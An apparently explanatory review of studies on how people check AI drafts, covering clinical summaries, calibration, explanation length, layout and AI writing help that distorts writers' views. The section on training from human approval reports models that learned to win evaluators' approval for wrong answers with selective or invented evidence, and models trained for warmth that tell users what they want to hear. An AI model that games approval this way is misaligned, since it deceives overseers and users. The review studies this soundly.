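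Job experience seems to help less with errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the software failed to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

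### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give its advice in sentences, with reasons, so its advice is more like a draft than a BI-RADS category is. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model as they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the course did not prevent the effect. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course reduced the effect.

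*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to measuring how many errors an AI causes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and generated possible diagnoses. The doctors could see these diagnoses on screen in only some of the consultations, so the researchers could count how often a doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having seen it.

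When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see them and 38.8% if they were hidden. Taken at face value, about seven in ten of the matches in the group that saw the suggestions would have occurred anyway, because the cases misled both doctors and software. The remaining 17 percentage points may be overreliance caused by the AI, but with so few consultations the difference could also be due to chance (P = .09).

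Biro and colleagues' message experiment had no such comparison, so some of its misses may also have been coincidences. The Spanish result suggests that coincidences are common in difficult cases, and any estimate of automation bias that ignores them will be too high.

The assistant also helped the doctors. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and barred doctors in both groups from looking anything up, which they could do in real practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. A fairer comparison might well show a smaller benefit, but the doctors clearly benefited even though the assistant was imperfect.

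*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes another simulation, in which wrong AI advice reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals below their own baseline. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Sánchez offers a related explanation for the mixed record of medical AI. A radiologist can easily inspect a spot that the software has marked, but a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning needed to reach one. No trial has tested this directly, but it would explain why access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses even though the model did very well alone, since the doctors could not easily tell when to believe it.

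### When drafts beat unaided documents

Doctors' own discharge summaries are often poor, which is the best argument for letting software write the first draft. Imperial College London reports a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, about half with an AI-generated summary and the rest with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which were AI-generated. They were willing to approve 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' summaries with no more than minor changes.

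The AI summaries also scored better on safety. In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026), Yesil reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old, so current models might do even better.

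The assessors rated the AI summaries as the software produced them, so these figures do not measure what happens after a doctor reviews them. Most of the patients had also had short stays, with a median of three days. The two sets of ratings seem inconsistent. If 92% of the AI summaries were fit for approval and 26% had a harm score of 3 or more, at least 18% must have met both descriptions. The assessors may have thought that a small edit would remove the danger, but that would depend on a busy doctor finding what to edit, and doctors in the emergency department trial found only six of 22 wrong abbreviations.

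*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a less favourable result from a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. The total scores were equal, but the AI versions were more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI versions, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. The two hospitals' percentages are not strictly comparable because the assessment methods differed, but the Dutch physicians' summaries seem to have been much better than those in London. An AI draft that would improve on the usual summary in London might therefore be worse than the usual summary elsewhere.

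Song and colleagues' study in Seoul is more useful for judging the reviewers, because it separates the draft from what doctors did to it. The six emergency doctors wrote notes on 50 cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases in a new order. Three other doctors rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing their origin. The average scores were:

| Quality | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
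|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored better than the handwritten ones on every measure. But the doctors' edits made the original drafts shorter and, by these scores, slightly less complete and less correct. When a patient had seen at least one specialist, the raters also found the unedited draft more clinically useful than the edited note.

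Some of these differences may come from how the raters worked. Each rater saw the same draft six times, once for each doctor, and might have begun to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant. That analysis used far fewer ratings, so it does not show that the other differences were false. Raters agreed least about correctness, which editing lowered by only 0.07 points. Trimming would explain the lower completeness, but the lower correctness is harder to explain unless the doctors occasionally replaced something right with something wrong, as many people did when they checked Beck and colleagues' emissions figures.

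Average scores are also a poor measure of how well reviewers catch rare errors. Five doctors removed a splint treatment that had never taken place, but even if that error had cut one draft's correctness score from 5 to 1, the average over 50 drafts would have fallen by only 0.08. A hospital that dropped the review because editing lowered the average would save some time and have slightly better typical notes, but it would miss the rare invented treatment.

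The doctors in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds per note with a draft and 69.5 without, though they were seeing each case for the second time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those with AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and took longer to write referral letters.

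In live use, doctors appear to accept discharge drafts more readily than message drafts. Eleven hospital doctors at Stanford tried a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They used its text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), whereas average use in the early message pilots was about 20% at most. The doctors rated safety themselves, and a doctor who missed an error while reviewing a summary would probably have missed it when rating the summary too. A good safety record in this pilot is therefore weaker evidence than the London assessors' blind ratings.

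### Conditions for catching an error

Doctors seem to have done best when they knew the case and the draft contained something that clearly did not belong. The emergency doctors removed most of the unsupported additions, and five of the six doctors in Seoul noticed that the draft mentioned a splint that had never existed. Both groups knew things about the patient that they had not learned from the draft. A doctor signing a summary for a colleague's patient would have to look in the record for that information, and might not bother to. Neither study compared doctors who knew the patient with doctors who did not, so the benefit of knowing the patient is an inference from a few dozen errors, though it would be easy to test.

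To catch errors in the abbreviations, even a doctor who knew the patient had to compare the draft's wording with the original shorthand. The radiologists were all looking at the mammogram when they accepted the wrong category. The contradiction has to be easy to see for the person who is looking. Experience seems to help with this, but it probably has to be experience of the exact judgement at issue. A radiologist who has seen a thousand harmless funnels in brain vessels can dismiss a false marking quickly, but there is no reason to think she would be as quick to spot an out-of-date dose in a child's discharge papers.

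These studies are least reassuring about missing content. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information, while only 10% contained inaccuracies. Newer models may well omit less, but missing details were also the main concern in the Stanford pilot. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of their 50 drafts, then checked the notes that the six doctors had written by hand for the same patients. In 21 of those 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were unimportant, and they may be right. It also means that the doctors often had no fuller version of the note, on paper or in memory, that would have shown them what was missing.

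## Confident tone, length and layout: experiments on how an answer looks

A doctor who has nothing to compare a draft with can still judge it by how it reads. This is reasonable with human writing, because people who write clearly and lay out a page neatly have often been careful with the facts too. A busy reader can therefore use the prose to decide which documents need a closer look.

Suppose trainees at the invented housing association write 100 letters, 30 of them clumsy or untidy. Six of the untidy letters contain a factual error, and so do two of the 70 tidy ones. A manager who checks only the untidy letters finds six of the eight errors by reading 30 letters. Then the association buys a drafting tool. All 100 drafts are now tidy, and five contain an error. A manager who still checks only untidy letters reads none of them and misses all five errors.

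Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to the public, that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Readers may rely on these qualities most when answers are hardest to check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several LLMs over three rounds, and found that they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the rating forms also changed between rounds, and the evaluators may have grown tired.

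Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all experiments on tone, length and layout measure whether people accept a wrong answer, and few measure whether people try to check it. In several, the participants had no means of checking. The results show how people judge an answer from its text, but people reviewing a draft may behave differently when they have the file open beside it.

### Calibration and the reader's confidence

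Calibration is the match between how confident a person or system is and how often it is right. Suppose a reader judges 20 answers. She is 90% sure of ten, of which six are right, and 60% sure of the other ten, of which five are right. Her confidence is therefore 30 percentage points too high for one group and 10 points too high for the other. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

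calibration error = (10/20 × 0.30) + (10/20 × 0.10) = 0.20

A reader can be well calibrated and still not know which answers are wrong. Since 11 of the 20 answers are right, a reader who said "55%" every time would have a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the reader was more confident in the right one. Guessing gives 50%.

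Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to 301 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups had multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and others had trivia, which the researchers told them not to look up.

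The researchers also calculated the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
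|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, right answer favoured | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, right answer favoured | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, right answer favoured | 78% | 59% | 69% |

When participants read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities distinguished the two much better, so the text left out available information about which answers were doubtful.

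Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions used, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A participant who knew from experience that chatbots are good at trivia would look overconfident here, even though their trust was reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling which answers were wrong. All three models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

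### Wording that expresses doubt

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Readers' confidence rose with each step, for every model and both kinds of question. People evidently take a plain statement of doubt into account.

The instruction changed more than the tone, because explanations that opened with doubt often went on to give reasons for it. The experiment included one-line versions with only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure", but the main results combine these with the longer explanations.

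The last column of the table shows an estimate of what would happen if the wording reflected the model's own confidence. No participant used such a system. The researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match that confidence. They chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. For GPT-3.5, about half of the possible cut-offs gave at least moderate evidence that readers had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

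Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. A housing officer with access to the calendar could respond to a hint of doubt about the date by looking it up.

A pleasant tone does not necessarily make people careless. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people answered a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones. A polite tone made participants less susceptible to the invented answers. A reviewer will therefore not necessarily check a curt draft more closely than a courteous one.

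### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length and the wording of explanations. With GPT-3.5, for instance, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one 34 and a one-line version nine. Across the three lengths, participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer.

Longer explanations did not help people judge the answers. Averaged across the models, participants favoured the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with one-line versions, and the statistical evidence leaned towards no real difference. The bias towards longer text isn't specific to AI. The researchers cite an experiment in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive, even though the added text contained no new information.

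A long explanation at least gives a knowledgeable reader more to check. If a letter says that an engineer will visit on Tuesday, the officer can compare the date with the calendar. If it also says that the visit follows a call on 3 March, she might notice that no such call took place. The participants in this experiment mostly lacked the knowledge to use such details, so the result may not hold for experts.

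In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an LLM's step-by-step analysis and yes-or-no conclusion, and asked whether the response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the analysis, so the two no longer matched.

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that participants recognised a flawed response as wrong 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long. They suggest that a medium length may be best because it gives readers enough reasoning to work with but doesn't overwhelm them.

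That conclusion needs much more evidence. There were only seven flawed responses across the three lengths, an average of just over two per length, and each problem appeared at only one length. The results would look the same if the medium-length problems happened to contain the most obvious contradictions. The plausible ranges also overlap, at 13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%.

The low rejection rates are more informative than the differences between them. Random guessing would reject half of the flawed responses, but the whole plausible range for the rejection rate is below 50% for both short and long responses. Participants must often have accepted a conclusion that contradicted the analysis directly above it. Some did notice the switch at the end and mentioned it in written comments.

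### Reasons, sources and contradictions

An explanation can persuade people because its reasons are good or merely because it is there. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation and half included links to sources, in every combination.

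When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the response justified its answer. Explained answers without links averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong, so these ratings were almost no guide to whether an answer was true.

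Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time if it came with neither reasons nor links, and 27.6% of the time if it came with an explanation. Asking the same system another question is a weak way to check an answer, but how often people want to ask comes closer to measuring checking than how often they agree.

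Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would have chosen the wrong answer without Theta's help, so not every match is overreliance. The same was true of Cusacovich and colleagues' consultations with simulated patients. Comparing agreement with and without the explanation gives a better estimate of the explanation's effect, and for wrong answers the difference was less than five points.

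Links were more useful. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some participants wrote that the presence of links alone made a response more credible, so links may reassure readers who never open them.

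### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this trace helps people detect mistakes. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some mathematics and science but would struggle to solve problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different supporting text.

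| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The trace made people much more likely to accept right answers but left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, which could easily be due to chance, since each figure in the table comes from about 100 judgements.

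People who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it protected them poorly. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they also accepted more right answers than people who saw no text. These differences are small, though, and need to be confirmed by repeating the experiment.

Participants' impressions of the trace explain more about their judgements than whether they saw one. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, but finding a trace clear was little assurance that the answer was right. People may also have decided whether the answer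 was right first, then rated the trace to match.

### Whether visible mistakes prompt checking

If polish puts readers at ease, an obvious mistake might make them more careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

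The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Its value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, but bids fell by only six, so participants reacted only weakly to visible failures. They had to write the new instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

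A bid measures willingness to use the tool, though, not how closely someone will inspect the result. After a bad draft, a person might stop using the tool, or keep using it and read every line.

Kim and colleagues have more direct evidence. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the example about Brazil, Theta answered yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

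The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. But in an earlier study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and those who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions to resolve it. One participant saw two different dates for Tesla's first car and asked three more rounds of questions to work out which was right.

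A contradiction helps only if the reader notices it, and Friedman and colleagues' participants often didn't. It is also unclear whether an error in one part of a draft makes people check the rest. Biro and colleagues planted only one error in each flawed message, so their study could not test this. An experiment could put a harmless misspelling in the first paragraph of some letters and a wrong date in the last paragraph of all of them. If readers caught the wrong date more often in the letters with the misspelling, correcting spelling would remove a useful warning.

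### Headings, bullets and templates

The effect of layout is harder to assess than that of length or tone, because researchers tend to remove differences in layout before their experiments begin. When Kim and colleagues first collected answers from ChatGPT, the use of paragraphs and lists varied widely, so they then asked for a single paragraph each time to keep this variation from affecting the results.

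No experiment seems to have varied only the headings, bullets or template of an AI draft and measured how well people checked it. The closest is *HoT* (2025), in which 63 students judged whether an LLM's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Some saw key facts highlighted, and others saw the same text without highlights. Those who saw highlights were better at recognising correct answers. *HoT* compares this result to evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers, so highlighting may have made students more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Highlights also differ from ordinary formatting because they direct the reader to particular facts in the question.

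People sometimes give layout as a reason for trusting an answer. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who used an AI assistant to learn features of office software. Fourteen assumed its instructions were correct because the response was well formatted. One said the step-by-step arrangement made it possible to trust the assistant. But the steps were also specific and easy to follow, and the study had no group that received the same instructions in a plain paragraph.

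Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting an LLM's reasoning in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Fifty people looked for errors in versions that were either sound or contained a planted error. The overall favourite, chosen by 26% of participants, was a format that set out a plan before carrying it out. Participants located the error in 57.1% of its flawed versions and wrongly saw one in 19.2% of its sound versions. With a plain sequence of steps, the favourite of 22%, they located 95.5% of errors and wrongly saw one in 7.7% of sound versions.

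The formats also differed in wording and length, so layout alone may not explain the results. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so a sound version could have revealed the error in a flawed one. Each format received at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed versions, so the false-alarm rates differ by only a handful of answers. The difference in how well participants located errors is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

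Participants rated the plain steps the easiest format to understand and the one they would rely on most, and they were also best at finding errors in it. This also complicates the idea that polish makes readers less careful. Similarly, a bulleted list of dates and names in an office letter might look more authoritative than a paragraph, but it might also be easier to compare with the file line by line. Which effect is stronger could well depend on whether the reader intends to check.

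Public chatbot rankings show only which answers people prefer. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. In 2024, its operators recalculated the rankings to adjust for length, headings, bold text and lists. Several models changed places, and length had the largest influence of these features. This suggests that presentation wins votes, but a voter may prefer a bulleted answer because it is quicker to read, or even because it is easier to check. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the plan and the plain steps were almost equally popular, but people found far more errors in one than in the other.

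### Training on human approval

Developers have used such preferences for years. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a scoring system that predicts which answers people will like, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. The method rewards correct answers if the people comparing them can reliably tell which are right, but otherwise it also rewards whatever makes a wrong answer look right.

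In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this possibility with evaluators who had limited time to judge answers about long passages and computer programs. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they convinced the evaluators to approve more wrong answers. Some answers supported false conclusions with selective or invented evidence. The models are now old, but the same problem can arise whenever a model can win approval more easily than it can give an accurate answer.

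Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same process may account for the overconfident explanations in their experiment. People prefer detailed and generally longer explanations, so training a model on their choices could make its answers long and convincing in tone. Palod and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the appeal of one-sided arguments. They also cite later research in which training for warm, agreeable responses made models less accurate and more likely to give answers that users wanted to hear.

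Once an LLM's text contains an answer, the most likely continuation may be a defence of that answer, however uncertain the choice was, which could also explain the confident prose. Steyvers and colleagues propose this as an alternative explanation, but they tested neither one. The two could both be true, in which case changing the approval process would remove only part of the problem.

An office can create a similar pressure without training a model. Suppose the housing association tries two drafting tools and keeps the one whose letters staff edit less. The association can't tell from the edits alone whether that tool makes fewer errors or makes errors that are harder to notice.

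## Writers approving AI paragraphs about their own opinions

Many people in the experiments so far had a good excuse for accepting a wrong answer, because they didn't know the right one. That excuse is much weaker when the text describes the reviewer's own opinions. A woman who opposes a fuel tax doesn't have to look up her own view, so if she approves a paragraph that overstates her opposition, she has ignored evidence she already had.

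In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write about three political propositions each, such as whether the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers told writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two versions they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

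Like the doctors in Goddard's prescribing study, these writers had committed to a position before they saw the machine's answer. But the researchers picked the propositions at random, and not everyone had a settled view. The median writer rated their knowledge of the issue at 56 out of 100 and their confidence at 74. Some were probably working out what they thought as they wrote.

### Few edits, and small ones

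Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs. Most of the edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the paragraph before and after editing. The measure, called the Levenshtein ratio, starts from the smallest number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In one common version:

similarity = 1 − (characters changed ÷ characters in the longer text)

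Suppose an AI paragraph contains this invented sentence:

> I do believe that the government should give local councils more money to repair roads in towns.

If a writer disagrees and inserts "not" after "do", the sentence grows by four characters, including a space, to 100. The similarity is therefore 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. Replacing "money" with "funds" also changes four characters and gives almost the same score, although the first edit reverses the opinion and the second hardly affects it. In a 125-word paragraph, a similarity of 0.96 means about five words changed.

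For a third of the paragraphs, the model received only the writer's rating, such as 80 out of 100 on mandatory vaccination, and had to generate all the reasons. Even so, writers edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs for every type of input. The generated reasons may often have matched the writers' own, since many people share the same few arguments about a familiar issue. But writers must also have approved reasons they had not thought of, perhaps because they agreed with them when they read them.

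Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

The writers had little at stake in these paragraphs, though. They were paid volunteers on a research website, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more when their job or reputation is at risk. A study of letters to employers would test the result under higher stakes.

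### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. Each reader judged ten paragraphs on 29 qualities, including how extreme, confident or educated the writer seemed. The AI paragraphs included any edits, and the main analysis left out cases in which writers preferred their own version, so the remaining differences were in paragraphs that writers had approved.

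With AI, writers seemed more confident, by 7.4 points out of 100, and more extreme in their opinions, by 4.3. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers were more likely to think them well educated, well paid and native speakers of English. The researchers had separately asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes of this kind:

| Effect of AI on the paragraph | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
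|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| Politically more extreme | +4.3 | 35.0 |

The AI mostly gave writers what they wanted, along with some things they did not want. All three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and a version of GPT-4o, all from 2025 or earlier) had similar effects, and the input mattered more than the choice of model. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.2 points when the model had only the rating and 9.8 when it had the list of reasons. It fell to 5.9 when the model had to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.5 when it had to "rewrite" one. Giving an AI tool their own text to work from therefore seems to help writers get a fairer representation of themselves, but it does not remove the problem.

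When AI changes how a writer comes across, the new impression may be more accurate. For example, a more confident paragraph may better represent a writer who is surer than their hesitant prose suggests. Röttger and colleagues tested this by comparing readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. "Distortion" is therefore a fair word for the overall result, but not necessarily for every paragraph.

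The AI paragraphs were also more alike than the human ones. Readers' ratings of them varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities. For confidence, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 24.1 for the human paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI ones. No writer could have noticed this, because each saw only their own three paragraphs. Even the average shift of 4.3 points towards the extreme, which took thousands of readers to measure, would be hard to detect in a single text.

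### Overlooking the distortion or accepting it

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but approved paragraphs that made them seem so. They may have overlooked this effect, which would resemble Jovchevski and colleagues' weak form of automation bias. Or they may have noticed it and accepted it for the sake of clearer prose. That would hardly be automation bias, because they would have knowingly approved a slightly inaccurate paragraph.

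Röttger and colleagues used warnings to try to tell these explanations apart. They repeated the task with 669 new writers, most of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some messages mentioned unwelcome effects, such as AI's tendency to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Others mentioned welcome effects, such as clarity, and some mentioned both. No message reliably changed how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Writers in a comparison group, who saw no message, edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time.

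The researchers go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text. The warning described what AI tends to do, but writers more importantly needed to know whether it had done so in the paragraph in front of them, and in which sentence. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, find nothing that looked extreme and approve it. The groups were also fairly small (154 to 185 writers each), so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points in the editing rate.

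Warnings sometimes work. In a simulated medical task, participants followed fewer of an AI system's incorrect suggestions when a message emphasised the risk of error than when it gave the same information as an accuracy rate (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). A warning may have helped there and not with the political paragraphs because a medical suggestion can be plainly right or wrong, whereas being "somewhat more extreme than you" is a matter of degree.

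Another experiment, with 769 writers, seems at first to support the idea that writers make a deliberate trade. The researchers tried to make the AI paragraphs less extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. They then used the earlier readers' ratings to train two scoring systems. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The AI model wrote several candidates, and the software chose one whose predicted score was close to that of the writer's own paragraph.

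This cut the shift towards the extreme from 7.4 points to 3.4. The initial shift was larger than in the main study because the model always worked from the list of reasons. But writers preferred the AI version 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The less extreme paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the AI's advantage in clarity and in apparent confidence. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

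Writers clearly valued what they lost, but they may not have knowingly accepted the extremity. A writer who noticed the AI paragraph's clarity but not its extremity would have made the same choices. The reasons writers gave fit somewhat better with having overlooked the extremity. For about half of their preferences for AI text, they said it reflected their opinion more faithfully, which someone knowingly giving up some accuracy for clearer prose would not normally say. A more decisive test would show writers how strangers had rated both paragraphs, say 62 for their own and 75 for the AI's, and then let them choose. If most still chose the AI version, the trade would be deliberate.

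Writers might have good reason to accept the AI version. In a further experiment, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who could supposedly return some of a tripled sum. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. In another, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved people's opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. Both advantages were largest for the paragraphs that AI had changed most. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself increases trust and persuasion. But in many of the pairs that differed most, the human paragraph was probably unusually weak, and almost any competent rewrite would have done better.

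### Opinions that move towards the text

Both explanations assume that the writer's opinion does not change while they check the paragraph against it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested that assumption in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants wrote short essays in a program that offered phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers had set the AI to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view," and the tool offered to complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

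In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift was smaller among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing, so the information alone doesn't account for it. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of people with suggestions who accepted none of them, an influence that an edit log would not reveal.

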